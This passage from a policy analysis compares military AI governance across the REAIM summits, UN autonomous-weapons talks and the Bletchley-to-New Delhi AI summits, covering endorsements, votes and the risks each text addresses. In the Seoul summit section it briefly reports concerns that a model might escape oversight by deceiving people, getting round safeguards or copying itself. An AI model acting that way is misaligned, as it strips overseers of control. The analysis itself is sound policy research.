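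The official list from The Hague has 57 names (Government of the Netherlands, 2023), although press reports gave a figure of more than 60. In Seoul, 61 states supported the text, according to the South Korean Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024), and 96 countries attended, according to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit on Use of AI*. At A Coruña, 85 countries attended but only 35 endorsed the text at the summit, as Waldersee (2026) reported in *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military*. The Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) later listed 45.

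| | The Hague, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | A Coruña, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attendance | 80 government representatives | 96 countries | About 85 delegations |
| Endorsements | 57 | 61 | 35 at the summit, 45 later |
| United States | Endorsed | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| China | Endorsed | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

### Which risks the texts cover

The Government of the Netherlands' *REAIM Call to Action* (2023) is the most general of the three documents. It lists concerns about unreliable systems, human involvement, unclear liability and unintended escalation, and calls on states to write national strategies. It also warns that adopting AI too late "may result in a military disadvantage", an unusual risk for a text about restraint. Critics complained at the time that it did not address AI-guided drones, according to Reuters' *US, China, other nations urge ‘responsible’ use of military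 artificial intelligence*.

The Seoul text, available as Digital Watch's *REAIM Blueprint for Action* (2024), covers more of the dangers between states. It mentions an arms race and a lower threshold for conflict, and gives particular attention to AI-enabled weapons, decision-support systems and cyber operations. It also calls for human control over "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons.

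The Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *REAIM Pathways to Action*, the A Coruña text, gives officers much more practical guidance. It recommends testing each system for defined uses, keeping audit trails, reporting incidents and appointing an official responsible for AI. It says decision-support systems "should support, not replace, the exercise of human judgement", and that the right degree of human involvement depends partly on training and fatigue. This applies directly to a planner who approves a strike every 14 seconds, the example from Palantir's chief technology officer. However, each army may still decide what is appropriate.

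| Subject | The Hague | Seoul | A Coruña |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliability, bias, escalation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Arms race, lower threshold for conflict | No | Yes | No |
| Human control over nuclear weapons | No | Yes | No |
| Decision-support systems | Only in general terms | Yes | Yes |
| Data poisoning (planting false data to corrupt a model) | No | No | Yes |
| AI that matches or surpasses people in general | No | No | Yes |
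| Dependence on suppliers, developers' contract terms | No | No | No |

### Frontier models and their suppliers

None of the documents mentions frontier models. The A Coruña text comes closest, warning that "fast capability advances" may outpace the methods for checking that a system is safe. Its examples are artificial general intelligence, usually understood as AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, and artificial superintelligence, which would do it far better. It recommends no measures specific to such systems.

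The documents say little about companies. The Hague text acknowledges that AI is developed mostly in the civilian world and asks companies to share good practices, "bearing in mind" national security and trade secrets. The A Coruña text asks states to include testing requirements in procurement, which could give a ministry more leverage over a developer that won't let outsiders examine its model. None of the texts covers usage policies, lawful-use terms or a supplier's power to withdraw a model.

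Timing explains part of this. The A Coruña summit ended on 5 February, three weeks before the Pentagon's deadline for Anthropic, so few diplomats are likely to have been thinking about usage policies. But dependence on suppliers was already a familiar problem. In his speech on the opening day, Admiral General Teodoro López Calderón, Spain's chief of defence staff, called sovereign capabilities that limit "external dependence" an urgent priority for Spain and its allies (Revista Española de Defensa, *Artificial Intelligence in the Service of Peace*, 2026). Participants in the 2025 consultations had also raised supply-chain security, and Afina reports a view across the regions that companies play a decisive role in shaping military AI.

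The text contained no paragraph on dependence, even though the United States, whose companies it would mostly have concerned, had stepped back from the summit by then and had not led the drafting. The endorsing governments may still have feared annoying Washington, preferred to keep their procurement to themselves, or thought a different document would handle the issue. At the summit, UNIDIR and the UN human rights office launched a framework of voluntary guidelines for companies, which is also meant to give governments more clarity on buying AI responsibly. Microsoft and Hitachi America were among the collaborators, and UNIDIR was still looking for more.

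### The American and Chinese reasons

The United States actively supported the first two summits. At The Hague it launched its own Political Declaration on responsible military AI, which led to a plenary meeting and working groups before the process stopped in 2025. It sent a much smaller delegation to A Coruña than to Seoul and withheld its endorsement without publishing a reason.

The United States' *Explanation of vote* on a UN resolution about military AI in autumn 2025 comes closest to explaining why it rejected the A Coruña text. It rejects "any and all efforts by the UN to assert control over AI" and describes the resolution as a step towards "centralized control" over American warfighters. However, it also welcomes "engagement with nations on this topic outside the UN", and REAIM is outside the UN and has no control over states. In the same UN committee, the American delegation objected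 more broadly to control through "other global bodies", according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor*. The A Coruña text notes the adoption of the resolution that the United States had opposed, but this is a weak reason to reject the whole document.

US domestic policy is a more likely reason. Less than four weeks before the summit, the Pentagon published the strategy that envisaged no limits on AI beyond the law. A document recommending extra assessments, records and oversight did not fit well with that strategy, even though the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons already requires testing and senior review.

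China has also said little about its decisions. It endorsed the Hague text while recommending that states work through the UN. After Seoul, a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman described the principles that China's delegation had presented, but Fox News (2024) noted that she did not explain why China had stayed out. Just Security attributes the refusal mainly to the language on nuclear weapons. Two months after the summit, Presidents Xi and Biden jointly affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, so China may have objected more to the wording or the setting than to the idea. The Seoul wording also covered actions that inform such a decision, which could include using software to warn of an attack.

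The A Coruña text left out nuclear weapons, but China still did not endorse it. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* translates the Chinese account of the summit, in which the head of the delegation, Li Chijiang, called for weapons to remain under human control and for the UN to play "its due role". Most of this is compatible with the text. Jin Liang, a Beijing Daily reporter, offered several reasons for China's decision, including that phrases such as "responsible use" are vague and that the framework could entrench Western dominance. Jin was not speaking for the government, and the complaint about vagueness applies even more to the Hague text, which China accepted.

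The most consistent part of China's position is its preference for a larger UN role. The Trump administration wants the UN to have no role, so a host would find it hard to accommodate both governments.

### Whether the hosts softened the text

The missing nuclear paragraph is the best evidence that they did. Participants in the 2025 consultations had raised the danger of escalation involving nuclear-armed states, so lack of interest does not explain the omission. Leaving the paragraph out removed what was reportedly China's main objection.

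RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), from a Singapore school of international studies, finds the omission unsurprising, because nuclear-armed states do not want conditions on how they use their arsenals. All of them voted against or abstained on a 2025 UN resolution about AI in nuclear command systems. But the United States had endorsed the Seoul sentence, and Britain, another nuclear power, had co-hosted that summit. An expert commission set up through REAIM had since proposed a legally binding agreement on the subject, but Spain could have declined that much larger request and still repeated the milder Seoul sentence. It is unclear who wanted the sentence out. The hosts may also have thought repetition unnecessary, since the A Coruña text builds on the Seoul one and the UN had taken up the issue.

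The rest of the document suggests that the text was not simply softened. Spain added audit trails and incident reports a month after the Pentagon promised to remove obstacles to AI, which a host mainly concerned with pleasing Washington would be unlikely to do. Just Security's *Artificial Urgency* (2026) describes the A Coruña text as more prescriptive than its predecessor and links the absence of important states to that change. On this reading, Spain gave up some support to get a more useful text. The hosts probably became more cautious about how rival states threaten each other, but more demanding about how each state runs its own systems.

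### Whether other states held back

Several delegates told Waldersee that tension between the United States and Europe had made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements. In *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, Horowitz and Kahn similarly argue that a government unsure of its future relations with Washington or Beijing will find it hard to sign principles that either might oppose.

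The lists of endorsing states partly support this. Of the 57 states that endorsed the Hague text, 24 are missing from Spain's list of 45. Besides the United States and China, they include Poland, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which rely heavily on American protection against Russia and had good reason to avoid a quarrel with Trump. But Finland, Romania, Japan and South Korea also depend on the United States for their security, and all four are on Spain's list. So is Ukraine, which was at war and needed American help more than any of them.

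Poland and the Baltic states may instead have been reluctant to limit themselves while Russia did not. Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defence minister, described this as a "prisoner's dilemma", in which each government wants everyone to be careful but fears being the only one that is. Seven Arab governments are also missing, but it is unclear from the lists whether they refused or did not attend. Spain invited 160 countries, according to the Spanish Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *FAQS*, and only about half came.

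China's refusal to endorse the Seoul text did not visibly reduce support, since 61 states still endorsed it. Support fell only when the United States stayed out too, which suggests Washington's example matters more. But other things changed at the same time. The text became more specific, and Yasmin Afina, who advised on the process, told Waldersee that some states were uncomfortable with more concrete policies. The A Coruña summit also took place months later than planned, and RSIS thinks it lost momentum.

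A parallel discussion had begun at the UN. RSIS rejects this as an explanation for the lower support, because the Netherlands and South Korea sponsored the UN resolutions and meant them to complement the summits. That describes the sponsors' intentions well, but other governments might still have seen less need for REAIM once the UN took up the same subject. Many states in the 2025 consultations said they preferred the UN for talks between governments.

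American pressure, or the fear of it, probably dissuaded some governments from endorsing the text, but the lists don't show how many. Governments have not published their reasons, and at least ten added their names after the summit, when the United States' absence was already public. Some of them may just have needed time to get approval at home.

### What a non-binding text loses without them

The process arguably loses a great deal without American and Chinese support. The two countries have the most advanced military AI, so their promises of restraint would matter most. American companies also supply much of the technology that other armed forces use. Just Security argues that without American support, and with China unlikely to take a larger role, no major military power is strongly engaged in the process, which makes it harder for new norms to spread.

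An endorsement is a weak commitment, though. The United States endorsed the Seoul text in September 2024, but the text could not bind the next president. Sixteen months later, under that president, the Pentagon ordered its officials to accept no limits from suppliers beyond those set by law. When the United States did not endorse in 2026, it mostly showed publicly that its policy had already changed.

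How much the absence matters also depends on the recommendation. Britain can test its systems, train its officers and keep records whether or not China does the same, and doing so benefits its own soldiers and the civilians near them. These measures make up most of the A Coruña text. They also cover American models used by other countries, because the British Ministry of Defence can require tests of a model it gets through Palantir even if the United States never endorses anything.

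Other recommendations need rival states to take part. The A Coruña text suggests crisis communications to reduce the risk of unintended escalation, but that risk is small between countries such as the Netherlands and Spain. A line between Washington and Beijing would be far more useful, as would an exchange of information about how each reviews its weapons. Without the United States and China, the document has almost no value for this purpose. Russia was absent too. The organisers had not invited it to Seoul because of its invasion of Ukraine, according to DW's *China opts out of blueprint on military AI use*.

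### The middle powers' reply

Defenders of REAIM answer that it never belonged to the great powers. Horowitz and Kahn point out that middle powers started it and hosted every summit. They want these countries to continue without worrying too much about whether the United States and China take part, and to take over some of the training and policy help that the American Political Declaration once offered. In their view, the summits also connect UN diplomats, who tend to focus on restrictions, with armed forces that are already buying AI and want to use it safely.

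The hosts have achieved a fair amount on their own. They brought military AI to the General Assembly, where every state has a seat, and held consultations in regions that build few of the systems. Spain's list has twelve states that were not on the Dutch one, including Kenya, Ghana, Pakistan and the Philippines. The A Coruña text also covers some dangers that the earlier texts left out, such as poisoned data, unexpected behaviour and AI more capable than people. The last of these was added after the states most likely to build such AI had stepped back, so putting it on the agenda did not require their leadership.

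Middle powers added technical failures that any army might suffer, but nuclear weapons, an arms race and a lower threshold for war dropped off the list of risks, so the claim that these countries widened it is only partly right. The dangers that were dropped depend most on what the leading military powers do. But the Seoul text had included them with American support and without China's, so a leading state can also help to put an uncomfortable subject on the agenda.

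The A Coruña summit ended without a host for a fourth, and by March no country had publicly offered to hold one. RSIS suggests that another summit should produce guidance on carrying out the existing principles, rather than a new declaration. This would suit a group of middle powers, since they could compare test methods or procurement clauses without first working out what wording Washington and Beijing might accept.

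## Military AI and autonomous weapons at the United Nations

Many governments told the organisers of the REAIM summits that they would rather discuss military AI at the United Nations. They already do so in two forums. Parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers, have been discussing autonomous weapons for more than a decade. They decide by consensus, so a single state can block an agreement. The General Assembly took up the broader subject of military AI in 2024. A majority there can put a subject on the agenda, order a report or call a meeting, but its resolutions do not oblige any state to change what its armed forces do.

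| | Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons | General Assembly |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | 128 parties, by consensus | 193 member states, by majority |
| Subject | Lethal autonomous weapons | Military AI in general |
| Strongest possible result | A protocol that binds the states that accept it | A non-binding resolution, or a mandate for negotiations |
| Main meeting in 2026 | Review conference in November | Informal exchange in June |

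The consensus rule lets a state block a protocol on autonomous weapons even though the protocol would bind only the states that accept it. Russia could let others adopt one and stay out, but once most armies had accepted it, Russia would face complaints whenever it used a weapon that the others had banned. Blocking the negotiations avoids this. According to Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain* (2026), many major military states want to keep the talks in the Convention because they can prevent outcomes they do not want there.

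### What the expert group agreed in September 2026

The Convention's parties created a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) in 2016. In 2023 they told it to formulate by consensus "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (United Nations, 2025). The elements were meant for use in an agreement, which could be either a treaty or a political declaration. The group met formally for 30 days over three years, mostly to revise a draft that its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, had introduced in 2024. Reuters reported that by March 2026 he was calling progress urgent (Le Poidevin, 2026).

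The group adopted its report on 4 September. A week later, in den Bosch presented it to the committee preparing the review conference, where the parties would decide what to do next. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a machine-made transcript of the meeting, records his summary. The report describes what a lethal autonomous weapon is and confirms that international humanitarian law, which limits how armies may fight, applies to it. It requires human judgement and control and specifies how people are to exercise them. It also includes measures on accountability and on reducing risks throughout a weapon's life. These measures depend on users being able to understand what the weapon will do.

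In den Bosch called this a monumental result. Austria's delegate complained that important paragraphs had been removed and that a few delegations, which Austria did not name, had made fundamental changes at the last minute. The group's working rule made late changes easy. Its December 2025 draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), included a reminder that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus". A delegation could therefore accept a paragraph for two years and ask for its removal in the final week, when the others had to choose between a weaker text and none. Türkiye agreed to the elements but attached its own understanding of them, according to a United Nations transcript of the last session.

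The parties also disagreed about what the report was for. Austria wanted to negotiate a protocol based on the elements, and argued that another mandate only to deliberate would settle nothing. Russia welcomed the report but saw no convincing case for new restrictions. It stressed the advantages of autonomous weapons, said that each state should choose its own form of human control, and wanted the group to remain "a forum for discussions". Britain hoped for a mandate with broad support and China for one acceptable to all, but under the consensus rule either mandate would need Russia's acceptance.

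### How the definition narrows the subject

Any future rules will cover only the weapons that fit the definition. The GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025 defined a lethal autonomous weapon as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and other technology that could find, choose and attack a target without human intervention. Because it covers combinations, this definition is broader than one limited to the drone or missile itself. A model in a data centre that picks a target and a drone that attacks it could count as one combination, so OpenAI's cloud-only rule would not necessarily keep its models outside the definition.

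The condition about human intervention excludes much more. A person who approves each target the software proposes has intervened, even if the approval takes a few seconds, so decision-support systems fall outside the definition. Joris, Siatitsa and Falchetta (2026), in *Human rights in the shadow of military exceptionalism*, call autonomous weapons a narrow subset of military AI, although governments largely confined their discussions to these weapons until recently. The expert group had good reason to keep its subject narrow, because many planning tools have nothing to do with the use of force. But armed forces mostly adopt frontier models as decision-support systems, which the talks with the best chance of producing binding law did not cover.

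Delegations also argued over the word "lethal". Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, a newsletter by disarmament campaigners, warns that keeping the word would leave some types of autonomous weapon completely unregulated. Depending on how one reads "lethal", these could include weapons built to injure people or to destroy equipment. States that want to keep the word may be thinking of rocket-defence systems, which few people want to ban. An exception would protect these systems more precisely than the word "lethal" does.

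The draft's opening words, still in square brackets in December 2025, limited the elements to the Convention's scope, which is armed conflict. The elements would not cover a police force or border guard that used the same weapon in peacetime. This limit matters more in some regions than in others. Afina writes that UNIDIR extended its 2025 consultations with Latin American and Caribbean states to law enforcement, border security and organised crime to reflect the region's security problems.

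### A weaker mandate in November

Before the review conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding treaty within a year. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, had set 2026 as the deadline for starting such negotiations. The conference ended on 21 November with a mandate "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may carry no legal obligations. These details come from Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises the Guardian's reporting. States have until 2028 to finish the instrument.

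Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but accepted that one could see the glass as half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report. The new mandate goes a little further than the old one because the group must now work on an instrument, not only its elements. The mandate's verb, "elaborate", is also compatible with a treaty. The General Assembly used it in 2019 when it ordered work on a cybercrime convention, which it adopted five years later. But that mandate specified a convention, whereas this one leaves the instrument's legal status open. Beatrice Fihn of Lex International, which campaigns on international law, described the decision as postponing the issue for two more years.

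News reports agree that Russia objected but differ on who joined it. Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, writes that Russia blocked formal negotiations. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) also blames the United States, and the headline of The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* adds Israel. Under a consensus rule, one objection is enough to block a decision. If the American delegation knew that Russia would refuse, it could get the outcome it wanted while Russia took most of the blame. It is therefore unclear whether the United States would have blocked a treaty mandate on its own.

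Estimates of support for a treaty also vary. The Guardian reported that more than 100 states were pushing for new law and that an overwhelming majority at the conference wanted a treaty mandate. In August the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026) counted more than 70 states that said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text. Only 66 of them were parties to the Convention, but that is just over half of its members, so Russia held up a majority even on this lower count. The Guardian's larger figure probably includes states that want a treaty in principle but had not endorsed this text as a basis for negotiation, and perhaps some that are not parties.

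The Convention has passed no new rules regulating weapons in 30 years, the Guardian reported, although its parties agreed on a protocol in 2003 about clearing unexploded munitions after a war. Defenders of the consensus rule can argue that a ban on autonomous weapons has little value if the states building them stay out. In den Bosch made a similar point when he praised the Convention as a place where states with different security interests and technical abilities deal directly with one another. But Russia can take part for years without accepting any restriction, in which case its participation gives the other states nothing in return for the delay.

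### Votes in the General Assembly

The Assembly's work on military AI began with Resolution 79/239, which the Netherlands and South Korea sponsored in 2024. The resolution asked the Secretary-General to collect views and write a report. The United Nations published the report in 2025, with contributions from governments, the Red Cross, researchers and industry, among others. Resolution 80/58, of 5 December 2025, then called a three-day meeting to discuss the report. The Assembly also voted that month on AI in nuclear command systems, the networks through which leaders receive warnings and send orders about nuclear weapons.

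| Subject | Vote | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military AI | First Committee, 2024 | 165 | 2 | 6 |
| Military AI | First Committee, 2025 | 166 | 5 | 5 |
| Autonomous weapons | First Committee, 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 |
| AI in nuclear command | First Committee, 2025 | 115 | 8 | 44 |
| AI in nuclear command | Full Assembly, 2025 | 118 | 9 | 44 |

The First Committee, which deals with disarmament, votes on drafts before the full General Assembly does. In 2024 only North Korea and Russia voted against the draft on military AI, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*. The United States voted for it. Klare (2025) reported in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that the United States, Israel and Burundi joined the opponents a year later.

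Support for the resolution rose by one vote even though the United States changed sides. At the REAIM summits, however, far fewer states endorsed the text after the United States withdrew. Voting for an annual resolution that calls a meeting commits a government to much less than endorsing detailed guidance for its own army, so allies may have felt free to disagree with the United States at the UN. The comparison suggests that a leading state's example discourages others from supporting a text mainly when they would have to act on it themselves.

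The nuclear resolution, which demanded "human control and oversight" over nuclear command systems until states eliminate nuclear weapons, divided states differently. According to the United Nations, nine states voted against it in the full Assembly: Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, North Korea, France, Israel, Russia, Britain and the United States. RSIS reports that every nuclear-armed state either opposed the resolution or abstained, which would mean that China, India and Pakistan abstained. Britain and the United States had accepted the principle of human control at the Seoul summit in 2024, so they may have objected to the reference to eliminating nuclear weapons, or to the Assembly making demands about their arsenals at all.

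Austria's 2025 resolution on autonomous weapons called on the Convention's parties to finish their elements but did not create a rival negotiation. It had 30 co-sponsors, according to the coalition Stop Killer Robots. In October 2026, support for that year's version rose to 163 states, the coalition reported in *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The Dutch and South Korean resolution on military AI passed for a third year that autumn, according to *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year* on South Korea's official website.

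The UN calendar made it harder to use these majorities. The First Committee met in October, before the review conference in November. States that wanted the Assembly to start its own treaty negotiations on autonomous weapons would have had to give up on the Convention before its most important meeting in years. By the time the conference disappointed those states, the committee's session was over. The new mandate also lets opponents of Assembly negotiations argue until 2028 that the Convention is still dealing with the subject.

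### The first exchange on military AI, in June 2026

The meeting that Resolution 80/58 had called took place in Geneva on 15–17 June. It was open to every UN member as well as companies, academics and campaigners. Over 13 sessions, participants discussed the life of an AI system from design to use, along with cyber operations, biological and chemical weapons, accidental escalation and the gap between advanced military powers and everyone else. The meeting was an informal exchange of views, with no declaration to negotiate.

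The United States did not attend. Israel and most of the large technology companies that work with armed forces took no active part either, according to Joris and colleagues. The American absence was consistent with the US government's 2025 argument that deciding AI's future at the UN violates national sovereignty.

Decision-support systems received much more attention at the informal meeting than in the expert group. Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, reports that many participants thought such software raised the risk of civilian deaths and unintended escalation, because it speeds up decisions and leaves people less time to think. Some also warned about AI in nuclear command, and many insisted that only people should decide to use nuclear weapons. Any delegation could raise that subject at an informal meeting, whereas a consensus rule or a host anxious for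 endorsements might have kept it out.

States agreed less on what to do. Proposals ranged from a binding ban on using AI in targeting systems to a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. Russia firmly opposed any binding measure but was willing to continue the dialogue if states took decisions by consensus and all the big powers took part. It also criticised the REAIM summits, which it was not invited to, as a "destructive" attempt by a few countries to impose ready-made solutions. China supported a new UN process and a binding instrument on autonomous weapons, though Just Security expects it to be cautious about any rule that would limit its military advantages.

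Most states wanted a new UN process on military AI, and many favoured an open-ended working group, which any member state can join. Several asked for a precise mandate, for example on measures to build confidence between rival armies. Kenya told the meeting that it would host a fourth REAIM summit in Nairobi in April 2027. The summits had lacked a next host since A Coruña.

### Which risks different states put first

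UNIDIR's study of the 2025 REAIM consultations is the most detailed recent account of national views. Afina attended all five regional meetings. UNIDIR gathered views in plenary sessions and small groups, using a common set of questions about national priorities, existing policies and the future of the summits. Participants also worked through a fictional scenario about buying and using military AI. South Korea and Spain, two of the summits' hosts, funded the study.

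The study's summary does not give the number of states that took part, and it groups their views by theme and region, not by how advanced their armed forces are. It is therefore good evidence of what many governments worry about, but not of whether the leading military powers would rank the same risks differently. Only states willing to attend consultations for a summit took part, though these included the United States, which joined the meeting for Europe and North America in June 2025.

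Governments in every region worried that armed groups could obtain military AI, that it could be combined with cyber weapons, and that others could adapt civilian technology for war. They also raised concerns about unequal access to expertise, data and computing power, which affected both the risks they saw and the policies they could adopt. A state can have many of these concerns without owning advanced military AI. For example, a government fighting insurgents may reasonably fear a cheap drone with good software more than a mistake in the Pentagon's planning system.

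The leading powers took different positions at the UN. The United States warned mainly of a UN body gaining control over AI. Russia emphasised the benefits of autonomous weapons. China supported new rules while building up the forces they might limit. The difference was clearest in the vote on nuclear command, where none of the 118 states that supported the resolution had nuclear weapons.

However, the division between states with and without advanced military AI only partly explains their positions. South Korea has a technologically advanced army and a hostile, nuclear-armed neighbour, yet it sponsored the resolutions that put military AI on the Assembly's agenda. Burundi, which does not build frontier models, voted against them. Alliances, domestic politics and diplomatic habits also matter.

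### Why developers' contracts hardly came up

Delegates at the June exchange did not discuss what a developer or its government can do to an army's software, although recent events gave them good reason to. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk three months earlier, and the company's newest models were offline during the meeting because of the Commerce Department's order of 12 June. Ignorance of the problem might explain the same omission at A Coruña in February, but it cannot explain this one.

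Joris and colleagues found that the official discussions dealt almost exclusively with states and their duties under international law, and paid little attention to public procurement or the responsibilities of companies. All three work for organisations that campaign on digital rights, so they had more reason than others to notice this omission, but they describe the same pattern across several subjects. Most of the invited speakers were specialists in humanitarian law, and the UN's disarmament office ran the meeting. Such specialists naturally ask whether a commander can use a system lawfully, and are less likely to ask who may switch it off or change the model behind it.

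Companies came up in a few places. China accused the absent United States of weak oversight of its AI companies, but this was more a political attack than a proposal about contracts. Privacy International and the peace organisation PAX held a side event on large technology companies and the military. The most practical contribution came from Irma Arguello of the NPSGlobal foundation, who spoke at the exchange about international cooperation. In *International Cooperation and Capacity-Building as Practical Risk Reduction*, a brief based on those remarks, she warns that buying AI can make a state dependent on others. She suggests five governance questions to answer before signing a military contract, and covers audits, red lines and how to retire a system securely.

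Arguello's questions would be useful to a ministry with few technical staff, because it could use them in its next purchase without waiting for a treaty. But they help the buyer protect itself and do not address the interests of third countries, whose citizens may be the targets of software another government bought on secret terms.

The way the UN divides the subject also makes contracts easy to overlook. Its newer civilian AI bodies cannot discuss military uses, while its disarmament meetings concentrate on weapons and the law of war. An agreement like OpenAI's with the Pentagon belongs partly to both fields, since the company adapts a commercial model for military work. Governments may also prefer not to raise the subject, because a ministry that asked others to publish their contracts could expect the same request in return.

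### When a leading state can keep a subject off the agenda

The clearest case of a leading state removing a subject from formal discussion came from a third body, the UN Disarmament Commission, which is open to every member state and drafts recommendations by consensus. Many states wanted it to work on emerging technologies in 2026. The United States opposed the agenda item, and the Commission could meet only informally to discuss its working methods, according to Just Security. Russia then proposed holding talks on military AI in the same Commission, knowing that the United States would probably refuse and that Russia could still veto any decision there.

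In June the United States stayed away from a meeting it could not veto, and the other states discussed nuclear command and AI targeting without it. Its absence deprived them of information about the most widely used systems and made any promise of restraint less valuable, but it did not narrow the agenda. A leading state seems to have more power over what the UN discusses when it attends a forum that requires consensus than when it stays away from one that doesn't.

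That makes the consensus rule the best explanation for the missing treaty mandate in November and for at least some of the paragraphs that Austria found missing in September. Technical leadership is also part of the explanation, because a small state with the same formal veto would face much more pressure to give way. Russia, which used the veto most openly, is a major military power but not a leader in frontier models. Its armed forces and its war in Ukraine explain its behaviour better than its AI companies do.

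Differing priorities better explain why governments paid attention to armed groups and unequal capacity. Delegates were free to discuss contracts in June, so neither consensus nor American absence explains why contracts received so little attention. More likely causes are the choice of experts and the habit of treating military AI as a question about weapons. This resembles the bias that Bachrach and Baratz described, in which established practices keep an issue out without anyone voting it down. But there is no sign that a leading state arranged the neglect of contracts, and the sponsors of the next meeting could change it by inviting procurement officials and developers.

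States that want binding rules on autonomous weapons can also negotiate them outside the Convention. Supporters of bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions did this in 1997 and 2008, without the United States, Russia or China. Many armies accepted the bans anyway, though five European states near Russia have recently withdrawn from the mine treaty because they want mines for defence. A treaty on autonomous weapons would face the same difficulty once its members felt threatened by a country outside it.

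Just Security suggests that the proposed working group on military AI operate by consensus, as a compromise to make Russia and the United States more willing to join. The current American administration would almost certainly stay out anyway, so the rule would mainly give Russia another veto. The sponsors could limit that veto by requiring consensus only for the group's final recommendations and letting a majority choose the subjects. Russia could then still block a rule about developers' contracts, but it could not stop other states from discussing those contracts.

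## AI summits convened by leading states, from Bletchley Park to Shanghai

A government that convenes its own AI summit can decide whom to invite and what to discuss, whereas at the United Nations every member state has a seat and no single government picks the subject. Britain held the first in a series of such summits, the AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023. South Korea, France and India hosted the next three, and Switzerland will host the fifth in Geneva in 2027. The two leading AI powers have meanwhile started their own groupings, the American-led Pax Silica and China's World AI Cooperation Organization.

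### The four declarations compared

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) first lists everyday problems such as bias, privacy and accountability, but its longest passage on risk and its whole plan of work concern frontier models. It separates deliberate misuse from loss of control, in which a model acts against human intentions. Its particular concerns are cybersecurity and biotechnology, and it warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm".

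At the Seoul summit in May 2024, leaders treated innovation and inclusivity as priorities alongside safety. Of the three texts in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian government, 2024), the ministers' statement describes the dangers most precisely. A model might "meaningfully assist non-state actors" in making chemical or biological weapons, or it might escape human oversight by deceiving people, getting round safeguards or copying itself without permission. The ministers planned to identify the thresholds at which such risks become severe, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France.

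The Paris statement of February 2025 contains no such thresholds. Its signatories wanted AI to be "open", "inclusive" and "ethical", called for wider access and warned against market concentration, according to The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025). They also created an observatory, led by the International Energy Agency, to study AI's effect on energy. The British government did not sign and complained that the text did too little on national security.

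The New Delhi text, which the Embassy of India in Belgrade published as *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), covers seven themes, beginning with affordable access to AI. Its short passage on security recommends technical solutions, "industry-led voluntary measures" and suitable policies. The word "voluntary" appears ten times in the full text, which is under a thousand words long. The declaration notes AI's growing demand for energy and natural resources, but does not mention misuse, loss of control or catastrophic harm.

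| | Bletchley Park, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main emphasis | Frontier safety | Safety, innovation, inclusivity | Access, openness, sustainability | Access, adoption, development |
| Catastrophic or severe harm | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Loss of control | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Countries endorsing | 28 | 10 (leaders), 27 (ministers) | 58 | 87 |
| United States | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
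| China | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Military use | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Excluded | Not mentioned |

The European Union endorsed all four. The embassy's list for New Delhi includes Russia and Iran, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives a later total of 91 countries and international organisations.

The whole summit series leaves out armed forces. The Paris statement opens with a note, reproduced in Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025), that it covers civil uses only, "in line with the approach of previous Summits", so the governments at Bletchley Park and Seoul presumably shared this understanding without writing it down. In Seoul, ministers accepted a role in setting rules for "commercially or publicly available" frontier models, a phrase that would probably not cover a version that a developer builds only for the Pentagon. Their warning about chemical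 and biological weapons also concerns non-state actors, not governments.

There was a practical case for leaving military matters out. The REAIM summits on military AI had begun nine months before Bletchley Park, and China and the United States might not have endorsed a text that also covered their armed forces. But the same companies sell the same models to civilian and military customers. Governments discussed frontier models in most detail at Bletchley Park and Seoul, but they did not discuss the models' military use there, and the REAIM texts do not mention frontier models.

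### Why catastrophic risk disappeared from the texts

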